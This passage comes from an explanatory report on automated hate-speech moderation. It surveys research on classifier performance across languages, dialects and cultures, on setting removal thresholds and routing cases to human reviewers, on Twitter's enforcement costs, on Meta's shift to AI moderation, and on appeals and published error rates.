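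*Multi3Hate* (Bui, von der Wense and Lauscher, 2024) takes another approach, keeping the content the same and changing the language. The researchers produced 300 memes in English, German, Spanish, Hindi and Mandarin, with native speakers correcting the translations. At least five people in each of the US, Germany, Mexico, India and China labelled every meme in their own language. The researchers then showed all the versions to five models from 2024. In 42 of 50 combinations of model, language and type of input, the model's answers were closest to the American labels. The best model scored 75.8% against American labels and 63.1% against Indian ones. Writing the prompt in the local language made little difference.

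That looks like a problem of norms, although leniency may explain part of it. Americans called 51% of the memes hateful and Chinese annotators 63%, so a model that rarely flags anything will tend to match the American labels more often. The memes also came from an English-language website.

Bui and colleagues asked seven people with ties to both the US and India why the two countries had disagreed. Language errors explained 5.2% of the disagreements. Social norms and sensitivity about minorities explained 53.6%, and another 31% came from history, politics or stereotypes that people in one of the countries might not know. For example, only Germans found a meme about arriving "just in time for new year in cologne" hateful. Hundreds of people reported sexual offences committed in Cologne on New Year's Eve 2015, which set off a dispute about refugees. Some Americans might have agreed with the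 Germans had they known this, so the 31% may be due as much to missing facts as to different values.

A low score in a new language can also come from a change in the labelling rule. *The Cross-Domain Generalization Cost of Offensive Language Detection* (2026) tested a model trained on one English dataset. Its macro-F1 was 0.795 on that dataset, 0.431 on the English part of a second dataset and 0.254 on the Arabic part. Two thirds of the total drop appeared before the language changed, so comparing only the first and last figures would overstate the effect of moving to Arabic. The first dataset emphasised swearing and direct insults, while the second included a lot of indirect prejudice.

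### When the model doesn't understand the language

For AfriHate, native speakers labelled tweets in 15 African languages as hate, abuse or neither. Muhammad and colleagues compared GPT-4o, a 2024 model with 20 examples in its prompt, with AfroXLMR-76L, a much smaller model that they fine-tuned on all 15 languages. These are some of the macro-F1 scores:

| Language | GPT-4o | Fine-tuned small model |
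|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| Zulu | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Hausa | 0.59 | 0.78 |
| Xhosa | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| Tigrinya | 0.56 | 0.74 |
| Somali | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Yoruba | 0.71 | 0.59 |

The small model did better in 12 of the 15 languages. It did badly in Yoruba mainly because it missed or mislabelled most of the hateful posts. Its F1 on that label was 0.12, against GPT-4o's 0.53. The dataset contains only 150 hateful Yoruba posts, which may be too few to learn from, although the model did well with about as few in Zulu.

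More capable models don't necessarily close the gap. In October 2026, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, tested five open systems in 11 languages. The systems had to distinguish sentences that imply hate without slurs from harmless sentences that look hateful, such as counterspeech. The table gives the chance that a system scores a randomly chosen hateful sentence above a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing. The last column is a comparable measure of how well individual native speakers did:

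| Language | Qwen3Guard, 0.6 billion weights | Qwen3Guard, 8 billion | PolyGuard, 7 billion | Native speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| Spanish | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| German | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| Arabic | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.92 |

The larger models did much better in nine languages but hardly any better in Arabic and romanised Hindi, even though PolyGuard's training covered both. The larger Qwen3Guard missed 9% of the implied hate in English and 77% in romanised Hindi. Two of the researchers work for Tuteliq, a company that builds detection systems. The safety models are meant for judging requests to a chatbot, and the researchers tested them on a different task, so a general model with a full hate-speech policy might do better.

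Rankings of languages can mislead, because some language will come last by chance even if the true error rates are equal. Sabadin and colleagues calculate that if a system's true error rate were 10% in each of ten languages, a test with 100 sentences per language would still show an average gap of 9.2 percentage points between the best and worst. With 400 sentences, the gap would be 4.6 points. The gap between 9% and 77% is far too large to be due to chance.

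Results on ordinary posts are less consistent. *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested public models on random tweets from one day in 2022. It scored them by average precision, which summarises precision across all thresholds. The best model for each language averaged 23.1% in five European languages and 9.3% in Arabic, Indonesian and Turkish. But English scored 10.1%, about the same as Arabic, and a sample from India scored 42.9%. Hate was several times more common in the Indian sample than in most of the others, which makes a high score easier to get.

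### Spelling, mixed languages and translation

What people write online usually differs from the documents that models learn from. *Content Moderation in the Global South* (Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur, 2025), a report from the Center for Democracy and Technology, examines this difference in Maghrebi Arabic, Kiswahili, Tamil and Quechua. Tamil speakers often use Latin letters and switch to English mid-sentence, while much of the available training text is government documents or classical literature. Young Kenyans use Sheng, a fast-changing variety of Kiswahili. Quechua is mainly a spoken language, so people who speak the same dialect may spell a word differently.

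Arabic speakers also write in Latin letters, sometimes with digits for sounds that English lacks. The word for "my dear" may appear as "habibi", as "7abibi" or in Arabic script, and a word list should include all three. Some users deliberately change their spelling to evade moderation, for instance by leaving the dots off Arabic letters. Standardising the spelling before classification can help with both kinds of variation, but the program that does this must account for the dialect.

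Another common shortcut is to translate posts into a language the classifier handles well. A representative of one social media company told Elswah and colleagues that the company sometimes machine-translated Quechua into Spanish for review. Moderators in the Tamil study reviewed machine translations into English without being told the original language. Translation can remove an insult before the classifier receives the text, for example by turning "aboki" into "friend".

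*From Native Memes to Global Moderation* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) found that translation usually made models worse at detecting hateful memes from six language communities. The researchers translated only the captions, not any text inside the images, so some of the loss may come from the mismatch between the two languages. A platform with no usable model for a language may still prefer translation to having no detection at all, but it should also show reviewers the original meme.

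### Borrowing training data

When labelled posts in one language are scarce, a developer can train the model on another and hope that what it learns transfers. English alone is a poor choice. *From Specialization to Generalization* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a multilingual Qwen model on English hate speech generally made it worse at classifying hate speech in other languages, particularly slurs.

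Bokaei, Magdy and Webber (2026), in *When Does Hate Transfer?*, fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on different combinations of 14 languages. These are some of the macro-F1 scores, out of 100:

| Test language | Trained on that language | Trained on all 14 | Trained on a selected group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persian | 80 | 64 | 83 |
| Bengali | 79 | 66 | 83 |
| Malay | 78 | 62 | 80 |
| Hindi | 85 | 73 | 90 |
| Spanish | 90 | 95 | 96 |
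| English | 96 | 98 | 97 |

Combining data from all the languages helped those such as English and Spanish but badly hurt several with less data. Combining smaller groups of languages helped nearly every language, by about three points on average. Persian did well with Arabic, Urdu and Indonesian, so the languages in a group need not be closely related. Bokaei and colleagues chose groups of languages that had already worked well together in their data, so the gains may be smaller on other data.

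Models trained on one language recognised crude abuse in another more reliably than allusions. A model trained on Spanish recognised a Chinese post that called a feminist a brainless bitch, but missed one that blamed the Yang family for ruining a Tang emperor's reputation, a historical reference used to belittle women. A model trained on Korean did much better on posts like the second one.

Developers can also have language models label ordinary web text. *Toward Generalized Cross-Lingual Hateful Language Detection with Web-Scale Data* (2026) found that training on such labels raised F1 by 10.6% for a model with 1 billion weights but only 0.6% for one with 14 billion. The labels are therefore an inexpensive way to improve a small classifier, but they probably add little that a large model hasn't already learned.

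### Dialects of English

Classifiers can treat even English speakers worse because of their dialect. In 2019, Maarten Sap and colleagues found that models trained on widely used hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. As Sabadin and colleagues recount, annotators became significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive when the researchers told them its probable dialect. Part of the bias therefore came from the labels, apparently because some annotators had mistaken unfamiliar speech for rudeness. Another 2019 study, by Thomas Davidson and two colleagues, found the same kind of bias in classifiers trained on five Twitter datasets.

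The bias persists in models still in use. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, tested toxic-bert, a popular small classifier. On average, it gave text in African American English toxicity scores 1.8 times as high as those for text in standard American English, and "identity hate" scores 8.8 times as high. These ratios don't show how many posts a platform would wrongly remove, since very low scores can differ by a factor of eight and still all fall below the threshold for removal.

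There is less evidence about dialect and moderation in the newest general models. Badhe and Tiwari found that Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite often mistook African American English for hate speech until its policy had more exceptions, which suggests that instructions can reduce at least some of the bias. A 2024 study in *Nature* by Valentin Hofmann and colleagues, cited in *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), found that language models make covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect, though those decisions were not about moderation.

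A platform can add dialect to its minimal pairs by having dialect speakers write examples such as "She be late every day" and "She's late every day", which the classifier should label the same way. Arabic needs similar tests, because Elswah and colleagues report that models handle Maghrebi dialects worse than other popular dialects in the region.

### Whose labels do models match?

People who share a language can still disagree across countries about what counts as hate speech. *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2023) introduced CREHate, a set of 1,580 English posts. Five people from each of Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the US judged each post, and the majority decided their country's label. All five countries' labels matched on only 56.2% of the posts.

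That figure overstates the effect of nationality. Any two countries agreed on 78.8% of posts on average, while two groups of five annotators drawn at random from all the countries agreed on about 81%. Nationality therefore added only about two percentage points of disagreement. The effect was larger for some pairs, such as Singapore and South Africa, which agreed on 74%. In *Multi3Hate*, where the countries also spoke different languages, the average was 74%, compared with 79% for random groups, and the US and India agreed on only 67%.

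A November 2023 version of GPT-4 matched 80.6% of the labels from American annotators in CREHate and 74.7% of those from Singaporean annotators. On posts where all five annotators from a country had agreed, it matched 95.3% of the American labels and 87.1% of the Singaporean ones. The gap was wider on these posts, so noisier labels from Singapore don't explain it.

Training can apparently narrow this difference. *CALM* (2026) introduces a model designed to account for culture. It averaged 94.05% across the five countries on posts of this kind and varied much less between countries than the other models tested. This is the developers' own result, and it excludes every post that people within a country disagreed about, though platforms may need the most help with those posts.

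### Naming a country or a persona

The easiest remedy is to tell the model which country to consider. Lee and colleagues tried this by asking GPT-4 whether a post was hateful "in Singapore". Its agreement with Singaporean labels fell slightly, from 74.7% to 73.3%. When they asked about Britain instead, it matched 73.5% of the Singaporean labels. Adding a country changed between 6.5% and 8% of the model's answers, but didn't bring them closer to the views of people who lived there.

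The model may have lacked information about how the countries differ. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) compared four models' estimates with surveys of how people in different societies judge everyday behaviour. The average correlation across societies was between 0.23 and 0.33, where 1 is perfect. The study wasn't about moderation, but naming the country can't help a model much if it captures little of how norms vary.

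Personas have a similar problem. *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?* (2025) shows that giving a model different personality types changes its hate-speech labels, but the new labels aren't necessarily better. A developer who writes "You are a Kenyan woman" should check that the answers match Kenyan women's labels better than answers from a British persona do. Even then, Kenyan women disagree with each other, and the prompt doesn't specify which of them to imitate. *Seeing Hate Differently* (2025) tests prompts that also include a person's earlier labels, which provide some evidence of what that person considers hateful.

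Local examples are a promising way to adapt a classifier. Wang and colleagues gave vision-language models one example per label, chosen by native speakers, and found that this often improved detection of hateful memes. Prompts in the local language greatly helped one small model, InstructBLIP, but made little difference to Gemini 2.5 Flash. When GPT-4o mini had no examples, it did worse on average with these prompts because it began to flag local slang even in harmless or sarcastic memes.

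### Choosing a remedy

The remedies have different strengths, and a platform will usually need more than one:

| Remedy | What it can fix | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Local annotators | Unfamiliar words, dialects and references, and labels that reflect foreign norms | They take time to recruit, and their majority may share a prejudice |
| A separate model for a language or group of languages | Poor understanding | It needs enough labelled posts, including hateful ones |
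| A culture-specific prompt | Missing facts that somebody can write down, such as the local meaning of a slur | A country's name alone adds very little |
| A local policy | Rules that don't suit a particular place | It gives governments and majorities more influence |

Local annotators should come first, because without their labels a platform can't tell whether the other remedies worked. They need to be local in a fairly strict sense. Elswah and colleagues found that a Tunisian moderator might have to review posts from the Gulf, and that Kenyans did most of the Kiswahili moderation, including for Tanzania. Muhammad and colleagues couldn't find suitable annotators on the usual crowdsourcing sites, so they trained native speakers and appointed a lead for each language to check quality.

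The annotators' definitions and examples can then go into a prompt. In *AfriHate*, GPT-4o's average score was about nine points higher with 20 examples than with none. Training a separate model becomes an option once there are a few thousand labelled posts.

### One worldwide standard or many local ones

Whether the rule itself should change from country to country is a separate question. Elswah and colleagues found that Meta, X and YouTube apply largely the same policies everywhere, while TikTok adapts some of its policies by region or country. TikTok allowed Kenyan creators to post about khat, a plant that people chew as a stimulant, but removed such videos from Tanzania. Its moderators would remove a video of a woman in short sleeves if it came from a Gulf country but leave up the same video from Tunisia. *Trading nuance for scale?*, a study of 439 million decisions by eight very large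 platforms, found that the platforms enforced most of these decisions automatically and uniformly across Europe.

Companies give several reasons for a single standard. Two people who post the same thing get the same treatment, moderators have only one policy to learn, and a company can refuse a government that asks for a special rule against its critics. Elswah and colleagues regard it as an open question whether a single standard prevents government interference. Local rules do make moderation harder, as moderators for TikTok often forgot which interpretation applied where.

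The main objection to a worldwide standard is that it usually starts as a local one. Tamil users said platforms left up caste-based harassment because American policies didn't list caste as a protected characteristic. In the Quechua study, moderators worked from a policy translated from English into Spanish and then into Quechua. They sometimes left up abusive posts because the terms in them had no Spanish equivalent and so broke no written rule.

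A local standard can turn the majority's prejudice into a rule. If most people in a country find posts about gay rights offensive, a policy that follows national norms may silence the people who most need to argue against those norms. Elswah and colleagues raise the same concern about women's rights and political speech.

One post in CREHate called Malays' "holier than thou" attitude sickening. Australian and British annotators judged it hateful, but Singaporeans didn't. The Singaporeans may have understood the remark better, but their label may instead reflect how the non-Malay majority feels about an insult to Malays. If Malays, a minority in Singapore, made up 15% of the annotators, a panel of five would include none of them 44% of the time. When it did include some, the others could usually outvote them.

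Much of the dispute becomes easier to resolve once a platform separates learning how people are abused locally from letting local opinion decide what is allowed. Learning that "aboki" can be an insult, or that caste is a common basis for abuse, helps a classifier apply a shared rule against attacking people for their background, so Nigeria and India don't need separate rules. Adding caste to the worldwide list of protected characteristics would also protect Tamil speakers in London. Removing posts because a local majority dislikes a group is different, since it takes protection away from the people the rule was meant to help.

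A reasonable default is to use the same protections everywhere, apply them with local knowledge, and allow local exceptions only where the platform can publish a reason. This isn't neutral, because somebody still has to choose the protections and people in some countries will reject them, but it does make the choice visible. Before adopting a local exception, the platform should ask people from the groups it would affect what they think of it, and record their answers separately from the national majority's.

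## Setting thresholds and sharing decisions with human reviewers

Of the 1,000 random Bluesky posts in ModerationBench, 27 broke the rules. Gemini 3.5 found about 18 of them but also flagged 15 harmless posts, while Bluesky's own system found about 3 and raised no false alarms. Majumdar and colleagues collected 1.14 billion posts between March and December 2025, which means that Bluesky's users write about a million posts every six and a half hours. At the same rates, each million would turn out like this:

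| | Gemini 3.5 with the full policy | Bluesky's own system |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful posts caught | 18,000 | 3,000 |
| Harmful posts missed | 9,000 | 24,000 |
| Harmless posts flagged | 15,000 | 0 |

The true false-positive rate could be above zero. A system that wrongly flagged 0.3% of harmless posts would have about a one in twenty chance of flagging none of the 973 in the sample, and it would wrongly flag nearly 3,000 posts in a million. The published recall figures for these posts all match multiples of 1/24, so the tests may have covered only 24 of the 27 harmful posts. With so few posts, Gemini's true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.8.

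Gemini catches 15,000 more harmful posts than Bluesky's system but also wrongly flags 15,000 more harmless ones. It is therefore the better choice only if missing a harmful post is worse than flagging a harmless one. Gemini's much higher F1 doesn't show which system is better, because F1 doesn't reflect how much harm each kind of error does.

### Choosing a threshold

When a classifier gives each post a score, the platform makes this choice by setting a threshold, the score above which it acts. Suppose the score is the probability p that a post breaks the rule. Leaving the post up has an expected cost of p times the cost of a missed violation. Removing it has an expected cost of (1 − p) times the cost of a wrong removal. Removal is the cheaper option when p is above this threshold:

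threshold = cost of a wrong removal / (cost of a wrong removal + cost of a missed violation)

*Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (Yadav, 2026) uses this formula to compare ways of dividing work between a model and human reviewers. If missing a death threat is nine times as bad as removing a harmless message, the threshold is 0.1. If wrongly removing a news report is four times as bad as leaving up a rude one, the threshold is 0.8. How bad a mistake is also depends on the action. Removing a post harms its author more than adding a warning label that readers can click past, and suspending the account does even more harm, so the same score might justify a label but not a suspension.

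Yadav also includes a third option, sending the post to a person for a decision at a fixed loss. Suppose the loss is 40 for a missed threat, 10 for a wrong removal and 2 for a moderator's time, in whatever units the platform chooses. The policy with the lowest expected loss is to leave up posts with p below 0.05, remove those with p above 0.8 and send the rest to a moderator. Without a moderator, there would be a single threshold at 0.2. The calculation treats the moderator's decision as final, without assuming that it is correct.

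Any threshold implies a judgement about how bad a wrong label is compared with a missed post, though nobody can look this up. Bluesky's public code adds the self-harm label when an outside vendor's score reaches 0.96, and the pornography label when the score for sexual activity reaches 0.90. If those scores were true probabilities, the self-harm threshold would mean that wrongly labelling a post as self-harm was 24 times as bad as missing one. Probably nobody at Bluesky believes this. More likely, the scores aren't probabilities and somebody chose a number that seemed to work.

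Changing the prompt can have much the same effect as changing the threshold. In the same benchmark, Gemma 4 had a precision of 0.42 and a recall of 0.67 with the full policy. With examples, its precision was 0.31 and its recall was 0.92. Per 1,000 random posts, using examples catches about 7 more harmful posts and wrongly flags about 30 more harmless ones. Examples are worth using if a missed violation is more than about four times as bad as a false alarm, even though they lower F1.

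Human review makes false alarms less harmful, because a moderator can dismiss them before anyone loses a post. A moderator checking 100 posts an hour would need about 430 hours to review Gemma's flags on a million posts with the policy, and 800 with the examples. But reviewers can't catch harmful posts that the model doesn't flag. A platform with enough moderators should therefore set a lower threshold for sending posts to them than for removing posts automatically.

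### Confidence and disputed posts

The formula works only if a score of 0.8 means an 80% chance of a violation. Yadav, who works at Google, tested an unnamed commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text. The 142,658 test comments came from Civil Comments, which records the share of raters who called each comment toxic. When the model gave a probability of 0.97, only 49% of raters on average had called the comment toxic. Rescaling the scores reduced the average gap on ordinary traffic from 0.33 to 0.13.

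Picking the posts on which the model was least confident did not help to find the ones that raters disagreed about. The correlation between the model's uncertainty and the raters' disagreement was −0.04. For example, the model gave a probability of 0.96 to "Thank you for clearly demonstrating your lack of a functioning brain", which 59% of raters called toxic. The model may have been so confident because the sarcasm is easy to recognise, but people disagree about whether a remark like that is toxic or merely rude.

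Yadav got better results by asking the model six narrower questions, such as whether the comment was an insult, a threat or obscene, and measuring how uncertain the answers were. This uncertainty correlated at 0.60 with the raters' disagreement. The gain was much smaller on a set of 435 comments that several models scored, where the chance of ranking a disputed comment above an undisputed one rose only from 0.56 to 0.61 (guessing would give 0.5). Two specialist toxicity models, Perspective and Detoxify, were already less confident about disputed comments, and the extra questions made them worse at finding these comments. Confidence can therefore reveal disagreement in some models, and a platform should test whether it does in its own.

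The unnamed model's confidence was still the better guide to which automatic decisions were likely to be harmful. These can differ from the decisions that raters dispute. If a missed violation is nine times as bad as a wrong removal, the threshold for removal is 0.1. A comment that half of the raters call toxic is well above that, so removing it clearly does less harm on average than leaving it up. The decision is close for a comment that only one rater in ten objects to. A platform should send moderators comments like that one if it wants them to prevent harmful mistakes, or comments that split the raters if it wants them to settle disputes.

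### Using disagreement to choose cases for people

Wawer and Chudziak (2026), in *Knowing When to Escalate*, looked for disputed posts by making a model disagree with itself. They gave GPT-5.4-Nano, a small OpenAI model, five different prompts. One emphasised preventing harm, and the others emphasised context, community norms, free expression and the law. For each post, the five versions separately decided whether to keep or remove it and explained why. A second program measured how similar the explanations were. The researchers then sorted 1,000 English posts from a hate-speech dataset into four groups:

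| Explanations | Verdicts | Posts | Average human disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | At least four of five agree | 41 | 0.59 |
| Different | At least four of five agree | 197 | 0.34 |
| Similar | Split three to two | 127 | 0.81 |
| Different | Split three to two | 635 | 0.73 |

The last column shows how widely the human annotators' ratings of a post varied, on a scale from 0 to 1. The full method had a correlation of 0.41 with this measure, compared with 0.26 for a single model's stated confidence and 0.34 for the split in the five verdicts alone. When one post was randomly chosen from the most disputed quarter and another from the rest, the full method had a 72% chance of ranking the more disputed post higher, compared with 61% for stated confidence. This is an improvement, but the method still misses many disputed posts.

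The verdicts split on 762 of the 1,000 posts, so sending every split to a person would hardly reduce the workload. Wawer and Chudziak suggest concentrating on the 127 posts where the explanations were similar but the verdicts differed, since the five versions seem to have interpreted these posts the same way but weighed the considerations differently. That group is small enough to review, but even if all 127 were among the 250 most disputed posts, reviewers would see only about half of the 250. People disagreed more about posts with similar explanations and matching verdicts than about posts where the verdicts matched but the explanations differed, even though the first group looks the safest to automate. That group has only 41 posts, so the difference could be chance.

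One of the 127 was a complaint that "these people" had lost touch with reality and were destroying everything "we built". The versions focused on harm and community norms chose to remove it, and those focused on free expression and the law chose to keep it. The split could reflect a conflict of values, but it's also unclear from the post who "these people" are. If the previous message was about Somali immigrants, the rule probably applies, and if it was about the board of a golf club, it probably doesn't. A moderator who receives the post without that message can't judge it any better than the model can.

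The method needs five model responses per post, which is expensive for a large platform. When all five prompts were the same, it did no better than measuring how much the explanations differed, so the extra responses help only if the prompts take different perspectives. Wawer and Chudziak didn't test whether professional moderators made better decisions about the posts the method selected.

Disagreement between models may be more useful for revising the rule, as He and colleagues did with their tutoring codebook, than for sorting live posts. Nakamura and colleagues recommend revising the rule this way before anyone labels the full collection. A platform could do the same with a few thousand posts a month. If the models keep disagreeing about the same exception, one change to the policy may settle thousands of later cases, whereas sending each case to a different moderator would produce inconsistent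 decisions.

### What happened to hateful tweets

Choosing cases carefully doesn't help much if there are too few people to review them. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, measured how much hate speech Twitter removed and estimated how many moderators it would have needed to do better. They started with all 375 million public tweets from 24 hours in September 2022, collected about ten minutes after posting. For each of eight languages and four countries where English is widely used, they drew 30,000 tweets at random and another 15,000 favouring those with more likes, replies and shares. Three native speakers labelled each of the 540,000 tweets under Twitter's policy, with moderate agreement (Fleiss' kappa of 0.50).

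On average, 0.29% of tweets in the eight languages were hateful, or about 225,000 new ones a day. Five months later, only 20.4% of the hateful tweets were gone, including any that users had deleted themselves. Twitter had certainly removed the 8.6% whose authors it had suspended. Hateful tweets were at most a few percentage points more likely to disappear than comparable harmless ones, while scams were 29 points more likely and adult content 17. Tweets calling for violence disappeared no more often than other hateful tweets, but there were too few of them to detect a modest difference.

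Twitter changed owners about a month into those five months, and the new owner cut staff. Tonneau and colleagues think most removals happen in the first month, when the earlier team was still in place, so they attribute most of the results to that team.

Automatic removal would not have worked well because, in every language, a threshold high enough to avoid most false alarms missed most of the hate. GPT-5.1, released three years after the tweets were posted, caught a lot of hate but had very low precision. Many of the false alarms were insults that didn't target a protected group. The older specialist models were much better at ranking tweets than at classifying them. About half of the hateful tweets were among the 3.2% with the highest scores. If 2,900 of a million tweets were hateful, reviewers who read the top 32,000 would find about 1,450 of them, or one for every 22 tweets they read.

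The researchers then simulated a system in which moderators start with the tweets that combine a high hate score with a lot of early engagement. Three people review each tweet, and each person reads 100 tweets an hour. With the staffing that the company reported in 2023, this would prevent an average of 24.5% of engagement with hateful tweets across six languages. English, French and German would see a meaningful reduction, but Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese would see almost none. Preventing 80% would cost much more:

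| Content | Estimated yearly cost | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| English, worldwide | 1.3% of Twitter's 2021 revenue, about $66 million | 10% of global turnover, under the UK's Online Safety Act |
| German | About $21 million | €50 million, under the German law then in force |
| All eight languages | 7.9% of revenue, about $400 million | No single law covers all of it |

Tonneau and colleagues conclude that hate speech persists because of how platforms spend their money, not because of technical limits. Their figures support this fairly well for English and German. Moderating all eight languages would cost 7.9% of revenue, which is a large expense, and better models would reduce it because moderators would read fewer harmless tweets. The estimate is based on wages of $20 an hour for English, adjusted for prices elsewhere, so training, management and counselling would presumably add to it.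 But a platform might not need three people to review every tweet. A company also compares the cost of moderation with the fine it expects to pay, which may be far below the maximum. The German law was in force when people posted these tweets, yet hateful German tweets were no more likely to disappear than those in other languages.

### Meta's move to AI moderation

Meta is replacing much of its human review with AI. Meta (2026) announced in March that it would introduce more advanced systems across its apps over the next few years, once each had consistently outperformed its current methods. The company said that in early tests the systems caught twice as much prohibited sexual solicitation as its review teams, with an error rate more than 60% lower. They would work in the languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas Meta had previously covered about 80 languages. Meta would rely less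 on outside moderation companies, but people would still make the highest-risk decisions, including on appeals against disabled accounts.

Meta has moved quickly to replace human review with language models. According to a Financial Times report from June, summarised in The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, the models had taken over about half of the review requests that people used to handle, and Meta planned to raise the share above 90% for some types of content by the end of the year. Meta had also cut about 8,000 jobs across the company that spring, a tenth of its workforce, according to The Straits Times' *Fear and anger brew inside Meta amid AI frenzy* (2026).

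On 25 November, the Guardian published a report by Aisha Down on Meta employees' concerns. *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) recounts their complaints that the AI systems miss nuance, particularly outside English, and take down posts that should stay up. Users also find it harder to get a mistake corrected. *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026) quotes the report on "skeleton teams", some of which had lost half or two thirds of their staff. Meta replied that in its latest tests the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and found 10% more violations. It added that users can appeal.

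Both accounts could be accurate. Suppose human reviewers make 100 mistakes, 90 of them in languages the AI handles well and 10 in other languages. If the AI makes 20% fewer mistakes in the first group and 50% more in the second, the total falls by 13%, to 72 + 15 = 87, but users of the other languages are considerably worse off. These numbers are invented, and Meta's statement includes neither a breakdown by language nor the underlying error rates.

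The number of decisions also matters, as one employee told the Guardian, according to Bot Mutiny's *Meta Employees Tell Guardian AI Moderation Mistakes Can Happen at Greater Scale* (2026). If the AI makes 87 mistakes where people would have made 100, but reviews twice as many posts, the total rises to 174. Some of the extra decisions will be correct removals that nobody would otherwise have made, so a higher total isn't necessarily bad. But comparing error rates can't show whether users face more wrongful removals than before.

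Neither side's evidence settles the matter. Meta is testing its own product and hasn't explained who decided which answers were correct. The employees are anonymous and are more likely to hear about failures than about decisions that went well.

The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, is conducting an outside assessment of the new system, to which it has confidential early access. In *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), published on 1 October, the Board asks for public comments on when to send cases to people, how to handle appeals and how to audit these systems. Its co-chairs (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues) had already responded to the March announcement in *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*. They welcomed the possibility of fewer wrongful removals and less distressing work for reviewers,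 but urged Meta to publish its test results across cultures and conflict zones. Confidential access may help the Board give better advice, but the public can't check Meta's figures unless the company releases them.

### Appeals, explanations and published error rates

An appeal can supply a fact that the classifier didn't have. If a platform removes "Happy birthday, you useless piece of crap", the sender can explain that she wrote it to her brother, and he can confirm it. In *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, written for the digital rights group EFF, York and McSherry (2026) argue that users should be able to add such context and that people should decide appeals promptly. Running the same model again on the same information would probably repeat the mistake.

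Having people review appeals costs much less than having them check every decision, though reviewers make mistakes too. If Gemini flagged 33,000 posts in a million and the platform removed them all, an appeal rate of 5% would produce 1,650 cases. At ten an hour, which leaves time to read the conversation, one person could decide them in about a month. If people with harmless posts appealed at the same rate as everyone else, those cases would include 750 of the 15,000 wrongful removals. The other 14,250 would stand, so appeals can't make up for a badly chosen threshold. Appeals by authors also can't reveal abuse that the model missed, so people who report abuse need a way to challenge a decision to leave it up.

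An explanation makes an appeal more useful because the user knows what to dispute. If the notice says only "You broke our harassment rule", the birthday sender has little to answer. If it says "This insults the person you sent it to, and we found no sign that you know each other", she can see that she needs to show they know each other. The notice should identify the rule and disclose whether a person or a model made the decision. Language models can write such notices cheaply, but a plausible explanation may have no basis in the policy, as Meta's researchers found when they trained models for moderation. A platform should therefore check a sample of explanations against the rules they cite.

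Published error rates would let outsiders see problems that individual appeals don't reveal. York and McSherry cite leaked Meta documents showing that its systems for detecting terrorist content wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic posts "77 percent of the time". This presumably means 77% of the deletions were mistakes, since deleting 77% of all nonviolent Arabic posts would have removed most of the Arabic on Facebook. A useful report would avoid that ambiguity by giving precision, recall and the base rate for each language and type of harm, and by stating who assigned the correct labels.

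People can't learn how to write a message that gets through just from knowing that a system misses 40% of harassment in Tamil, so such reports can be published even though platforms may worry about evasion. Publishing an exact threshold might help people evade moderation. The share of successful appeals can't replace the figures in these reports, because it depends on who chooses to appeal.

The figures have to come from a sample that includes posts the system left up, labelled by people who haven't seen its decisions. The sample must be large for rare harms. At Twitter's base rate of 0.29%, auditors would need to label about 34,500 random tweets to find 100 hateful ones. They can reduce the work by sampling more heavily from posts with high scores and weighting the results to correct for it. They should still include some posts with very low scores to find coded insults that the model doesn't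 recognise.
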